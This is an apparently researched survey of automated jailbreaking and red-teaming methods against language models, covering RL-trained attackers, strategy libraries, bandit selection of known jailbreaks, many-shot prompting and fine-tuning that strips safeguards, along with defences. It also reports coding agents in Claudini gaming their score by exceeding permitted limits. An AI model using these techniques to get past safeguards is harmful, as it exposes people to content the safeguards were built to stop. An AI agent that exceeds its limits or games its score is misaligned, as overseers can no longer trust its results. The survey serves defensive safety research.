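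Hong and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty and found the same trade-off between variety and success as Perez and colleagues. In theory, the penalised objective has a varied solution, in which the attacker writes each prompt with probability proportional to π_ref(p) · exp(R(p)/β), but a small β removes most of that variety. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write the school play and the shopping list, whose average rewards are 0.60 and 0.50. A β of 0.05 makes the play about 7 times as likely as the list, and a β of 0.005 makes it about 485 million times as likely. Making β large enough to keep the prompts varied brings back the trade-off with success.

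Against two models trained to follow instructions, the novelty bonuses increased both variety and success. An attacker with only 137 million parameters, trained with these bonuses, also produced 196 prompts that drew replies classified as toxic from Llama-2-7B-Chat. The published examples are less impressive. In one, the target told the user that becoming a doctor wasn't feasible because the user was a language model, and the classifier gave this reply a 94% probability of being toxic. Some of the novelty seems to come from prompts that trigger new classifier errors.

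In later comparisons, *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that an attacker with novelty bonuses got no harmful replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat or Google's small Gemma-2b-it. The judge was Llama Guard, which may account for part of the difference from earlier results. Another likely reason is that the bonus is added to the reward. If only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, success contributes 0.001 to the average reward, and even a small novelty bonus outweighs it.

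### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee and colleagues instead changed what the attacker aims for. A generative flow network (GFlowNet) learns to produce each output with probability proportional to its reward. If three prompts have rewards of 4, 3 and 1 (invented numbers), an attacker that maximises reward always writes the first, while a GFlowNet writes them 50%, 37.5% and 12.5% of the time. The reward is:

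R(p) = J(p)^(1/β) · π_ref(p)^(1/γ)

J(p) is the judge's probability that the target's reply is toxic, averaged geometrically over several replies. π_ref(p) is the probability that an ordinary language model would write the prompt, which discourages gibberish. β and γ control how strongly the attacker prefers the highest-scoring prompts. Training minimises the following loss:

(log Z + log π_θ(p) − log R(p))²

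Z is a learned number that stands for the total reward of all possible prompts. If the loss is zero for every prompt, then π_θ(p) = R(p)/Z, so the attacker samples each prompt in proportion to its reward, as the researchers want. The attacker can also learn from stored prompts and deliberately randomised ones, so its training still includes alternatives that it would no longer write itself.

On its own, the first stage worked poorly against models with safety training, and its results depended heavily on β. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second stage. They saved all first-stage prompts that scored above set thresholds and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate them equally. This took about two hours, compared with nearly 42 for the first stage. The table shows the share of prompts that drew harmful replies after training against Gemma-2b-it.

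| Method | Gemma-2b-it | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3-70B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 98.45% | 0% | 0% | 90.81% |
| RL with novelty bonuses | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet | 11.57% | 5.15% | 13.21% | 43.64% |
| GFlowNet, then imitation | 85.16% | 27.39% | 52.01% | 66.63% |

The ordinary RL attacker had the highest success rate on the model it trained against, but it wrote almost the same prompt every time. That prompt failed on nine of the ten other models that Lee and colleagues tried, while the two-stage attacker had some success on all ten. A high success rate on one target can therefore come from a single prompt that rarely works on other models. However, the attacker could choose what to ask about, as in the early experiments by Perez and colleagues, and this usually makes the task easier.

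GFlowNets can collapse too. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) describes their training as notoriously unstable and notes that unreliable rewards make the collapse worse. Its method compares prompts in pairs. Log Z is the same for both prompts, so it cancels and the attacker doesn't have to estimate it. The method also masks noisy rewards and adds a term that keeps the attacker from getting stuck on gibberish.

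*VERA* (2025) approaches jailbreaking through variational inference, a standard way of approximating a complicated probability distribution with a simpler one. The usual objective for such a method, applied to prompts, is to maximise the average of:

log P(success | p) + log P(p) − log π_θ(p)

P(p) is the probability of the prompt as ordinary text. The last term favours spreading probability over many prompts, and at the optimum the attacker writes each prompt with probability proportional to P(success | p) · P(p). This is the GFlowNet's goal in a different form. This result holds only if the attacker model can represent the whole distribution. When it can't, this kind of objective tends to cover some of the successful prompts well and miss the others, so the attacker may still collapse.

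### Generated goals and repeated attempts

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, get much of their variety before training begins. The team, from OpenAI, used a language model to produce thousands of different goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for judging success. The attacker then trains on all of them. For each goal, it makes several attempts in a row, sees its earlier ones and earns more for departing from them. The reward for an attempt is a product:

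R = R_success × R_example × R_diversity × R_length

R_example rewards the first attempt for staying close to a sample attack written for that goal, and R_length penalises long prompts. The diversity term applies from the second attempt on:

R_diversity = 1 − max sim(φ_style(p_t), φ_style(p_T))

p_T is the current prompt, and the maximum runs over the earlier prompts p_t. φ_style is the embedding after the researchers have removed the part that encodes the goal, so the attacker can't score well just by mentioning different subjects. Multiplying the terms means that a novel prompt that fails earns almost nothing.

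The jailbreak experiments targeted GPT-4 Turbo. Style diversity was measured on the same reduced embeddings, and the figures are averages over three training runs.

| Method | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One example, no training | 0.67 | 1% |
| Ordinary RL | 0.05 | 96% |
| Novelty bonuses | 0.21 | 69% |
| Generated goals, single attempts | 0.31 | 89% |
| Generated goals, several attempts, style reward | 0.48 | 79% |

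The success rate that makes the last method look like a good compromise counts any reply that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as unsafe. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the replies met the assigned goals, success fell to 15% for single attempts and 3% for the methods with several attempts. The attackers had learned to get any unsafe reply, largely regardless of the assigned goal. On prompt injections, where success was measured only by the goal's own question, the full method succeeded 35% of the time with a style diversity of 0.62. Generated goals therefore seem to work better when attackers can't earn the reward more easily by ignoring them.

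### New wording or new strategy

Two prompts can share almost no words and still use the same trick. An attacker could turn the school play into a film script, a radio drama or a puppet show without exposing a new weakness in the target. In Tava's follow-up, the distance between the prompts' embeddings roughly halved during training in two of the three versions. A measure based on wording would have missed this collapse, because the variety of three-word sequences barely changed.

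Ordinary embedding distance has a different problem, because it mostly measures the subject of a prompt. Song and colleagues compared prompts for 50 harmful requests and found an average similarity of 0.717 between prompts with the same request and strategy. Changing the strategy lowered the average only to 0.649, but changing the request lowered it to 0.347. To avoid this problem, both they and Beutel and colleagues remove the request before comparing prompts.

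An attacker can also satisfy a diversity reward without changing anything important. Beutel and colleagues found that adding arbitrary text easily increased measured diversity. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points to similar behaviour in RL-Hammer, a prompt injection attacker trained with RL. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it repeated the same strategy and satisfied diversity rewards by changing letter case and wording or by adding irrelevant text at the start.

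He and colleagues then tested whether a larger collection of attacks makes a better training set for an agent. PISmith, the attacker that gives rare successes more weight, succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the training tasks against Qwen3-4B and produced 7,132 successful injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% of the tasks and produced 4,282. They trained agents to resist each collection, using either RL or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and then tested the agents on three kinds of attack that hadn't appeared in training. The table gives the success rate of the most effective of the three, so lower is better for the defender. PIPETTE's own attacks are in the last row.

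| Source of the training attacks | Qwen3-4B, RL | Qwen3-4B, SFT | Llama-3.1-8B, RL | Llama-3.1-8B, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 27.5% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| PISmith | 47.5% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| PIPETTE | 20.0% | 2.5% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collections left the agent less robust in three of the four cases. But the test had only 40 tasks, so each task is worth 2.5 percentage points. Two of the four differences between PISmith and RL-Hammer amount to a single task, and only the first of the four is large. It is safer to conclude that more attacks didn't reliably help.

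PIPETTE tries to reward new strategies directly. A language model reads each successful injection and explains how it diverts the agent, leaving out details of the task. One such explanation might be that the text pretends the user's task is already finished. A program condenses these explanations into a dictionary of recurring strategies, and another language model rates how fully the dictionary explains each new attack. The rating, called the explainability score (ES), runs from 0 to 1, and the coverage reward is:

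r_coverage = success × (1 − ES)

Success is scored as 1 or 0, so failed attacks earn no coverage reward. A reworded attack earns little because the dictionary already covers it. PIPETTE regularly rebuilds the dictionary and keeps the old strategies in it, so the attacker can't earn a fresh reward by returning to them.

He and colleagues built dictionaries from each attacker's successes against Qwen3-4B. Those built from RL-Hammer's successes explained unseen attacks with an average score of about 0.20, compared with about 0.60 for PIPETTE's. PIPETTE's training attacks also gave the lowest success rates in all four columns of the table. Its collections were also the largest, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variety, though PISmith's results make size alone an unlikely explanation.

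CoFiBreak, the attacker that Song and colleagues trained to spread a jailbreak over several messages, rewards variety in both strategy and content. A judge labels the strategies in each attempt, and the strategy reward is:

R_strategy = −Σₖ sₖ · log s̄ₖ + α · Σₖ sₖ · log sₖ

sₖ is the share of strategy k in the attempt, and s̄ₖ is its average share across the successful attempts at the same request. α sets how much the reward favours attempts that concentrate on a few strategies. If the group is 80% storytelling and 20% translation, an attempt that uses only storytelling scores −log 0.8 ≈ 0.22, while one that uses only translation scores −log 0.2 ≈ 1.61. The second term is zero for both.

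The content reward is 1 minus the attempt's highest similarity to another successful attempt in the group, measured on embeddings with the request removed. A similar term compares the attempt with prompts from earlier in training. An attacker that changes the strategy label but keeps the same persona and output format would therefore lose reward.

CoFiBreak succeeded on 98.8% of AdvBench requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct within ten attempts. SEMA, a similar attacker trained only for success, reached 97.1%, but CoFiBreak's diversity score was 2.1 times as high (0.3633 against 0.1741). Across equal numbers of successful attacks on three commercial models, CoFiBreak used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct strategies as SEMA. This count is more convincing than the diversity score because it used a different list of strategies from the one in training, whereas training had rewarded a measure similar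 to the diversity score.

The variety probably helped with transfer to Claude Opus 4.6, where CoFiBreak succeeded on 71.0% of AdvBench requests and SEMA on only 24.4%. But SEMA did better on GPT-5-mini, with 26.9% against CoFiBreak's 20.0% on the same requests. CoFiBreak's training also relies on a fixed list of strategies, so its strategy reward can't detect one that isn't on the list.

### The cost of variety

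Rewarding diversity can produce novel attacks that fail. CoFiBreak limits this by rewarding diversity only in attempts that pass an effectiveness threshold. When Song and colleagues lowered the threshold to zero, diversity rose from 0.2594 to 0.3214, but first-attempt success fell from 66.7% to 41.3%. Even with the threshold, roughly doubling the weight on diversity cut success within five attempts from 93.3% to 73.3%. These tests used only 30 requests, but the drops in success are large.

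Moderate diversity rewards can improve success because they keep the attacker exploring. Removing CoFiBreak's strategy reward lowered first-attempt success from 66.7% to 57.3%, and removing its content reward lowered it to 60.0%. Hong and colleagues saw a similar benefit on models that follow instructions. The right weight for these rewards depends on the target and task, and researchers usually have to find it by trial and error.

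Extra rewards also make training less predictable. In the experiments by Beutel and colleagues, the novelty-bonus attacker had a success rate of 69%, with a spread of 42 percentage points across three runs, which suggests that at least one run mostly failed. Their own method varied less, but they report that its results still differed considerably between runs and were sensitive to how they shaped the reward. With so few runs of each method, a single failure like the collapse of the NVIDIA team's attacker can change which remedy appears to work best.

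## Attackers that learn without changing their weights

An attacker can improve without changing its weights if it stores what it learns elsewhere. It can write notes on what worked and read them before the next attempt, or keep a tally of how often each known attack succeeds. Neither method requires a training run, so the attacker can even be a commercial model that only its developer could retrain. This counts as learning here only if the attacker keeps the record when it moves to a new request.

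### Records that last for one request

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, in which an attacker language model writes a prompt, the target replies and a judge scores the reply. If the attack fails, PAIR adds the prompt, reply and score to the attacker's conversation. The attacker then assesses what to improve and writes a new prompt. The target receives each prompt in a new conversation, so only the attacker has a record of earlier attempts.

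That record starts empty for every request, so the hundredth request takes as much work as the first. This makes PAIR closer to search, and Chao and colleagues describe it as a search algorithm.

Even within one request, the revisions seem to matter less than the design suggests. PAIR runs many short conversations in parallel, and it is most likely to find a jailbreak on the first or second attempt. In very long conversations, the attacker got stuck in a loop and did worse. Removing the instruction to assess improvements lowered success on Vicuna-13B from 93% to 87%, but the paper elsewhere reports 88% for what appears to be the same full setup, so the drop could be noise. Success fell to 76% without the examples in the attacker's instructions, which carry over from one request to the next but were written by people.

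TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), a later method by Mehrotra and colleagues, writes several revisions of the prompt at each step, discards those that have drifted from the request, and continues from the best of the rest. It searches more thoroughly than PAIR but, like PAIR, retains nothing from one attack to the next.

### A library of strategies

AutoDAN-Turbo keeps its record. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *AutoDAN-Turbo*, use four language models: an attacker, a target, a scorer that rates the target's replies, and a summariser that writes the notes. The system builds its library as follows:

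1. The attacker makes many attempts at a set of practice requests, without any suggested strategy, and the scorer rates each reply.
2. The system picks two attempts at the same request, one of which scored higher than the other.
3. The summariser compares the two prompts and describes what the better one did differently. It gives this strategy a name and a short definition, and stores the better prompt as an example.
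4. The system files the strategy under an embedding of the target's reply to the weaker prompt.

The last step determines when the attacker will see the strategy again. Suppose the target refuses a plain question about plum cake by citing its rules on recipes, and a version set in a school play scores higher. The system stores "school play" under that refusal. Later, the attacker asks about rye bread and gets a similar refusal, so the system retrieves "school play". Retrieval depends on the similarity between the target's replies, so the two requests can be different.

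The system selects the strategies among the closest matches that raised the score most. If one produced a large gain, the system instructs the attacker model to use it. If the gains were moderate, it suggests combining several strategies. If all the gains were small, it instructs the attacker to avoid those strategies and invent a new one. The first attempt at any request uses no strategy, because there is no reply to match yet.

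The summariser can still attribute a success to the wrong difference between two prompts. GRPO can make a similar error when it has only one success to learn from, but a person can read the summariser's entries and delete the wrong ones.

### How much the library contributes

Liu and colleagues didn't test AutoDAN-Turbo without its strategy library, so the library's contribution has to be estimated from other comparisons. The most useful one starts with a library of 21 strategies, built with Llama-2-7B-Chat as the attacker. They gave this library to other attacker models, first keeping it fixed and then letting the system add to it. The averages below, over seven targets, are calculated from their results.

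| Attacker model | ASR with the fixed library | ASR after further learning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 37.5% | 37.4% |
| Llama-2-70B | 41.5% | 43.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 48.9% | 51.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 49.7% | 51.6% |
| Gemini Pro | 49.1% | 52.0% |

The choice of attacker mattered more than the extra strategies. With identical notes, the best attacker did about 12 percentage points better than the worst, while further learning added at most 3. Gemma-7B clearly beat Llama-2-70B, which is ten times larger, so size doesn't explain the difference. Llama 2's heavy safety training may have made it more likely to refuse to write attacks. Llama-2-7B also added no strategies to the library against any target, whereas the other attackers in the table expanded it to between 23 and 35.

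None of this shows how the attackers would do without a library. The best evidence comes from the learning stage, where AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 11.3% of requests to Llama-3-70B with 10 queries per request, and PAIR succeeded on 9.5%. With 125 queries per request, AutoDAN-Turbo reached 63.8%, but PAIR had stopped improving at 21.5%. We would expect this if the library becomes more useful over time, although the two systems also differ in other ways.

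AutoDAN-Turbo needed an average of 6.7 queries per successful jailbreak, compared with about 52 for PAIR and TAP, not counting the queries used to build its library. The researchers tested it on the same requests it had learned from, so some stored examples may have been close to ready-made answers. This overlap probably had little effect, because the success rate fell by less than 4% on requests from other datasets.

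Designers of similar systems did remove the library, and their results suggest that it matters:

- *ASTRA* (2025) stores effective, promising and ineffective strategies separately. Its average success rate fell to 58.6% without the effective ones and to about 65% without either of the other two groups. A library with only success and failure labels also worked less well, because it couldn't favour strategies that had come close.
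- *Genesis* (2025), which attacks web-browsing agents, lost more from removing the library and the module that builds it than from removing any other component. Storing past attempts without scores was a poor substitute.
- *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) compared sources of attacks on Llama-3.1-70B. It succeeded 75% of the time with attacks designed by people, 78% with those its own agent had proposed and 82% with both.

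AutoDAN-Turbo also benefits from human-designed strategies, particularly when they are added late. Adding seven published strategies at the start raised its success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat by about 2 percentage points. Adding them after the system had stopped finding new strategies raised it by 4 to 5 points, probably because the library then held more strategies to combine them with.

Building a library takes a lot of compute, even though it involves no training. The full AutoDAN-Turbo library isn't public, and *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) reports that rebuilding one takes more than seven days on an A100 GPU, even with half the original number of rounds. New strategies became rare well before the end, so the researchers stopped early.

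### Counting successes

Hundreds of jailbreaks are already public, so an attacker who wants to use them mainly needs to learn which ones work on a particular target. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown odds. Each known jailbreak is a machine, and each request is one pull. The gambler has to balance trying machines that might be good against playing the one that has paid best so far.

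Thompson sampling, one of the algorithms tried, keeps a count of each attack's successes and failures. From these counts it estimates a range of plausible success rates for each attack, which is much narrower after two hundred tries than after two. It then draws one plausible rate at random for each attack and uses the attack with the highest draw. In the usual version, the draws come from a Beta distribution with parameters (successes + 1) and (failures + 1), whose mean is (successes + 1) / (tries + 2).

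Suppose an attacker has tried three attacks on the model that refuses to discuss baking (the counts are invented):

| Attack | Tries | Successes | Mean estimate | Chance of being used next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 58% | 60% |
| B | 10 | 2 | 25% | 2% |
| C | 2 | 1 | 50% | 38% |

Attack C gets more than a third of the next attempts despite its lower estimate, because two tries are too few to judge it reliably. If the attacker uses it eight more times and seven succeed, its record is 8 out of 10, and its chance of being used next rises to about 82%. An attacker that always chose the highest estimate would have continued with A and might never have learned how well C works. *LoopTrap* (2026) is an attack that tries to keep AI agents from stopping when they should. When its researchers removed exploration by making it always choose the strategy it rated highest, it settled on one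 within a few episodes, and its success rate fell by 6.1 percentage points.

Shukla and colleagues tested 70 known jailbreaks on 15 open models. Trying every jailbreak on all 9,036 practice requests would take about 632,500 queries per target. The bandit tries one jailbreak per request, so it needs only 9,036. With Thompson sampling, after practising on requests from other subject areas, the bandit succeeded on an average of 84.6% of test requests, compared with about 73% for the best single jailbreak. Allowing five different jailbreaks per request raised the average to up to 97%.

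The models answered 44% of the test requests with no jailbreak, so these numbers are less alarming than they look. The bandit also can't make any jailbreak stronger. Thompson sampling ignores the content of the request, so on a given target it can at best match the most effective jailbreak in the collection. It beats any individual jailbreak on average because the best choice differs between targets. On OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, it reached 49%, while a jailbreak that was among the best on other targets reached 6%. Algorithms that take the request into account could in principle do better, but they generally did worse, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why.

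An attacker might do nearly as well by using the same 9,036 queries to try each jailbreak on about 129 requests, then keeping the one that succeeds most often. Shukla and colleagues object that an unlucky order of requests could mislead this attacker. They constructed an order for Llama-3.1-70B in which it chose a jailbreak that later succeeded only 5.1% of the time, while Thompson sampling reached 67.2% on the same order. But an attacker can shuffle the requests, and 129 random trials are usually enough to measure a success rate to within about 9 percentage points. The bandit's real advantages are that it uses fewer queries on ineffective jailbreaks and can keep adjusting when the target changes.

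Bandit learning transfers well between related models. The researchers tested this with EXP3, an algorithm that learns a weight for each jailbreak and picks jailbreaks at random according to those weights. Weights learned on the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 gave 87% success on the 27-billion-parameter version, two percentage points less than weights learned directly on the larger model. Commercial systems were harder to jailbreak. In a small test on xAI's Grok, weights learned on Llama-3.1-8B gave 21% success, and the results varied with the settings and the time of day.

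### Agents that improve the attack algorithm

In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents such as Claude Code improve the source code of search attacks. The researchers gave the agents a collection of more than 30 published attacks, the attacks' past results and a program for testing new ones within a fixed computing budget. An agent reads the results, writes a new variant, tests it and starts again. Each variant joins the collection, so later ones can build on it. The resulting algorithms belong to the same family as GCG and need white-box access. The improved search method carries over to new requests, but each request still needs its own search.

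The agents' best algorithm succeeded on 80% of 40 unseen requests against an open OpenAI model that screens messages for safety, compared with 48% for the best published method. In another experiment, the agents developed algorithms on small, unrelated models, using the artificial task of making a model output random tokens. Without being adjusted for the new model or task, the best of these succeeded in 100% of prompt injection tests on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist such attacks. The best published method reached 82%, even after automated tuning.

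The agents depended heavily on the collection they started with. The table shows the best loss on the artificial task, where lower is better.

| Agent | All earlier methods provided | Only GCG provided |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 2.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 6.03 |

The agents with only GCG could also use the internet, where Claude found another published method, so agents starting from nothing might have done even worse. Most of the progress came from combining and tuning published methods. The few new ideas were mostly ways for a search to escape when it got stuck. *Claudini* suggests that the setup may partly explain this, because the agents could only test complete attacks and couldn't probe partial ideas as a human researcher would.

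Some agents also gamed the score. After running out of real improvements, Claude began exceeding the permitted limits and starting each run from the previous best result, which improved the training score but didn't help on unseen requests. GPT-5.5 found a shortcut in the artificial task within eight attempts and reached a very low loss, but its algorithm did worse than a tuned published method on prompt injection.

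The researchers conclude that anyone proposing a defence should, at a minimum, test it against attacks that a research agent has adapted to it, and that a defence that fails can't credibly claim to be robust. They also ask researchers who propose new attacks to compare them with tuned versions of older ones, since default settings make the older ones look weaker than they are. The argument for a minimum is convincing, given how much the agents gained from known ideas. Passing the test would prove less than failing it, because these agents only improved white-box searches for token strings, and a defence that stops those might still fail against a fluent prompt from a trained attacker.

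### Compared with training the weights

A written record is much easier to inspect than a set of weights. A red team can read AutoDAN-Turbo's library to see what the target is vulnerable to, remove bad entries and add its own. A bandit's counts show which known jailbreaks still need fixing. To get similar information from a trained attacker, the red team has to collect its prompts and work out what they have in common, as Tava did for the attackers that repeated themselves.

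A red team can also give the old library to a better model as soon as one appears, whereas replacing an attacker trained with GRPO would require a new training run. Because the attacker only has to read text, it can be a closed model, as Gemini Pro was in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

An attacker that learns without changing its weights can use only what fits in its context. AutoDAN-Turbo therefore retrieves a few strategies at a time, and a useful strategy has no effect if the system fails to retrieve it. PAIR's trouble with very long conversations suggests that a larger context wouldn't necessarily help.

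Closed models may also refuse to write attacks or make only a weak attempt. GPT-3.5 was the worst of the three attackers that Chao and colleagues tried in PAIR, with 69% success on Vicuna-13B, compared with 88% for the open model Mixtral and 78% for a copy of Vicuna. They attribute this partly to GPT-3.5's safety training and partly to the difficulty of making it follow the required format. Notes don't reliably overcome a model's reluctance to write attacks, but reinforcement learning can. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the reasoning model held back until they trained it.

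Notes also can't give the attacker skills it lacks. *Evo-Attacker* (2026), which attacks teams of AI agents that use tools, has both a memory of past attacks and weights trained with a version of GRPO. Removing the memory reduced its performance substantially, but removing the training reduced it more. Its attacks require planning over many steps, which probably makes training more valuable than it would be for a single-prompt attack.

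## Attacks that teach the target model

In the attacks described so far, the attacker learns while the target model stays the same. The target can also learn to comply, either temporarily from examples in its prompt or lastingly from training that changes its weights.

### Learning from a few demonstrations

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. For example, if a prompt lists three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, a model will usually supply the French, even without an instruction to translate.

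An attacker can teach the target to comply by showing it a series of harmful requests that an assistant appears to have answered. For a model that refuses to discuss baking, the prompt would contain several answered questions about cakes and pies, followed by the attacker's real question about rye bread. The attacker can reuse the same demonstrations for many requests.

In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured how the effect grows. The table gives success rates on AdvBench. A dash means they reported no result, usually because the prompt was too long for the model.

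| Demonstrations | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen-7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 8% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 5 | 45% | 12% | 43% | 1% |
| 10 | 87% | 58% | 50% | 46% |
| 15 | 89% | – | 55% | 79% |
| 20 | – | – | – | 81% |

The demonstrations also came from AdvBench, and the repetition among its requests probably helped the attack. On HarmBench, 20 demonstrations raised the attack success rate on GPT-4 from 11% to 65%.

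Wei and colleagues explain the effect by treating the model as a mixture of a harmful writer, with weight λ, and a safe one, with weight 1 − λ. Safety training makes λ small. Each harmful answer in the prompt is more likely to have come from the harmful writer, by a factor of at least e^Δ, so after k demonstrations:

odds of a harmful answer ≥ λ / (1 − λ) · e^(kΔ)

Suppose, for illustration, that Δ is 1. If λ is one in a thousand, the attacker needs seven demonstrations for even odds. If better safety training makes the model a thousand times less inclined to cause harm, reducing λ to one in a million, the attacker needs fourteen, only seven more.

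Few-shot results vary a lot between studies. *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) found that eight ordinary demonstrations never worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which is hard to reconcile with the 58% success rate that Wei and colleagues got with ten. Zheng and colleagues then changed the format of the demonstrations and searched for the best combination for each request. With three restarts of the search, four demonstrations succeeded on 96% of 50 AdvBench requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was harder to jailbreak, with success rates of 34% for eight demonstrations and 88% for 32. The search needs the target's output probabilities and starts again for every request, so this version is partly a search attack.

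### Many-shot jailbreaking

The early experiments stopped at 10 or 20 demonstrations because the models couldn't read longer prompts. During 2023, the longest context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues used the extra space for hundreds of demonstrations. Five demonstrations had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. On requests about subjects such as weapons and disinformation, the rate of harmful answers was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

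The demonstrations didn't have to cover the subject of the final request. Examples from many other categories of harm worked about as well on requests involving deception, although examples of discrimination alone failed. An attacker therefore doesn't need to already have an example of the kind of answer they want.

Anil and colleagues found that the effect follows a power law:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n demonstrations)] = C · n^(−α) + K

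- The left side is the average negative log-probability of a harmful answer, so lower values mean a more effective attack.
- n is the number of demonstrations.
- C sets the starting level, which the researchers call the intercept.
- α is the slope on a graph with logarithmic axes, and measures how fast the model learns from the demonstrations.
- K is the level that the curve approaches as n grows.

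This measure shows progress even while the model refuses almost every time, so developers can use it to forecast how many demonstrations an attack will need. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports the same kind of curve for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two-writer model is evidently too simple, because it predicts that the remaining gap shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations, faster than a power law.

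A model that resists every prompt that fits in its context window today may fail when the developer enlarges the window, even if nothing else changes. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also had steeper power-law slopes, because they were better at in-context learning in general. Anil and colleagues found power laws on harmless tasks as well, so suppressing in-context learning may also make the model less useful.

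### The slope and the intercept

A defence can raise C or reduce α, and the difference matters. In the invented example below, K is zero and the attack counts as successful once the negative log-probability falls to 2.

| Model | C | α | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Intercept doubled | 40 | 0.5 | 400 |
| Slope halved | 20 | 0.25 | 10,000 |

Doubling the intercept only delays the attack until the context window is four times as long. If the slope were zero, extra demonstrations would never help the attacker.

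None of the training methods that Anil and colleagues tried substantially reduced the slope for harmful answers. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raised the intercept, so an attack needed more demonstrations. Both also raised it when they trained the model to respond harmlessly to many-shot attacks of up to ten demonstrations. This may be enough to protect a model with a short context window, but combining the demonstrations with another jailbreak can lower the intercept again and reduce the number needed.

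Anil and colleagues measured the effect of changes to the prompt by success rate instead of slope, and the results were mixed. On requests involving deception, an attack with 205 demonstrations succeeded 61% of the time. Putting examples of refusals before the prompt reduced the rate to 54%, while putting warnings before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%. They didn't test whether the warnings made the model worse at ordinary tasks.

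The position of the safe text seems to matter. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, added one refused request to attacks with 32 demonstrations. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the success rate on HarmBench was 63.5% without this defence, 58.0% with the refusal at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end. Refusals of harmless requests rose by less than half a percentage point on that model, and scores on ordinary tasks barely changed.

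Chen and colleagues argue that the demonstrations act like temporary fine-tuning. As they added harmful examples, the model's internal representation of the same final request moved steadily from the region of harmful requests towards that of harmless ones. On this account, the single refusal moves it back. The drift suggests the account may be right, but the mathematical argument is an approximation that holds only for small changes. It also simply adds the effects of the demonstrations and the refusal, which doesn't explain why the same refusal works so much better at the end.

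The attack was much weaker on the commercial models in this study, with success rates of 10.2% on GPT-4o and 10.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro before any defence. The main results don't include a rate for the bare requests, so it isn't clear how much the demonstrations contributed. Some figures also conflict. For example, the success rate on Qwen2.5-7B with 32 demonstrations is 39.5% in one set of results and 22.0% in another. Most importantly, the main tests used existing attacks. An attacker who knows about the added refusal could adapt to it, and *Claudini* recommends testing for this.

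### Removing refusals by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning makes the change last. An attacker without the model's weights can use a fine-tuning service, where a customer uploads example conversations and the provider trains a private copy of the model on them. Businesses use these services to teach a model their own format or subject.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that a little training could undo the safeguards of that time. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's service for less than $0.20. A GPT-4 judge then gave its most harmful rating to the model's responses to 88.8% of 330 harmful instructions, up from 1.8% before the training. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, ten examples raised this share from 0.3% to 50.0%, and fifty raised it to 80.3%. The test instructions didn't overlap with the training examples, so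 the models had learned to comply with harmful instructions in general.

Customers can also weaken a model's safeguards unintentionally, by fine-tuning it on harmless data. After one pass through Alpaca, a widely used dataset of ordinary instructions and answers, the rate of harmful responses rose from 5.5% to 31.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% on Llama-2. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget some of its safety training, or that training it to be more helpful conflicts with its training to refuse.

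Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data helped but didn't fully restore the model's original safety. When Qi and colleagues added 100 safety examples to 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original model's 1.8%. They told OpenAI about the results before publication, and the fine-tuning service may have changed since.

### Jailbreak-tuning

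By 2025, some providers were screening training data more carefully, but Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found in *Jailbreak-Tuning* that fine-tuning could still remove models' safeguards. They tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1, three Gemini models, Claude 3 Haiku and two small open models. OpenAI's service and the Amazon service that offered Claude screened the data, but Google's didn't.

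One study compared plain harmful fine-tuning with jailbreak-tuning. Plain harmful fine-tuning trains the target on harmful requests with compliant answers. Jailbreak-tuning adds a jailbreak prompt to the requests, so the target learns to be especially susceptible to that prompt, which the attacker uses again after training.

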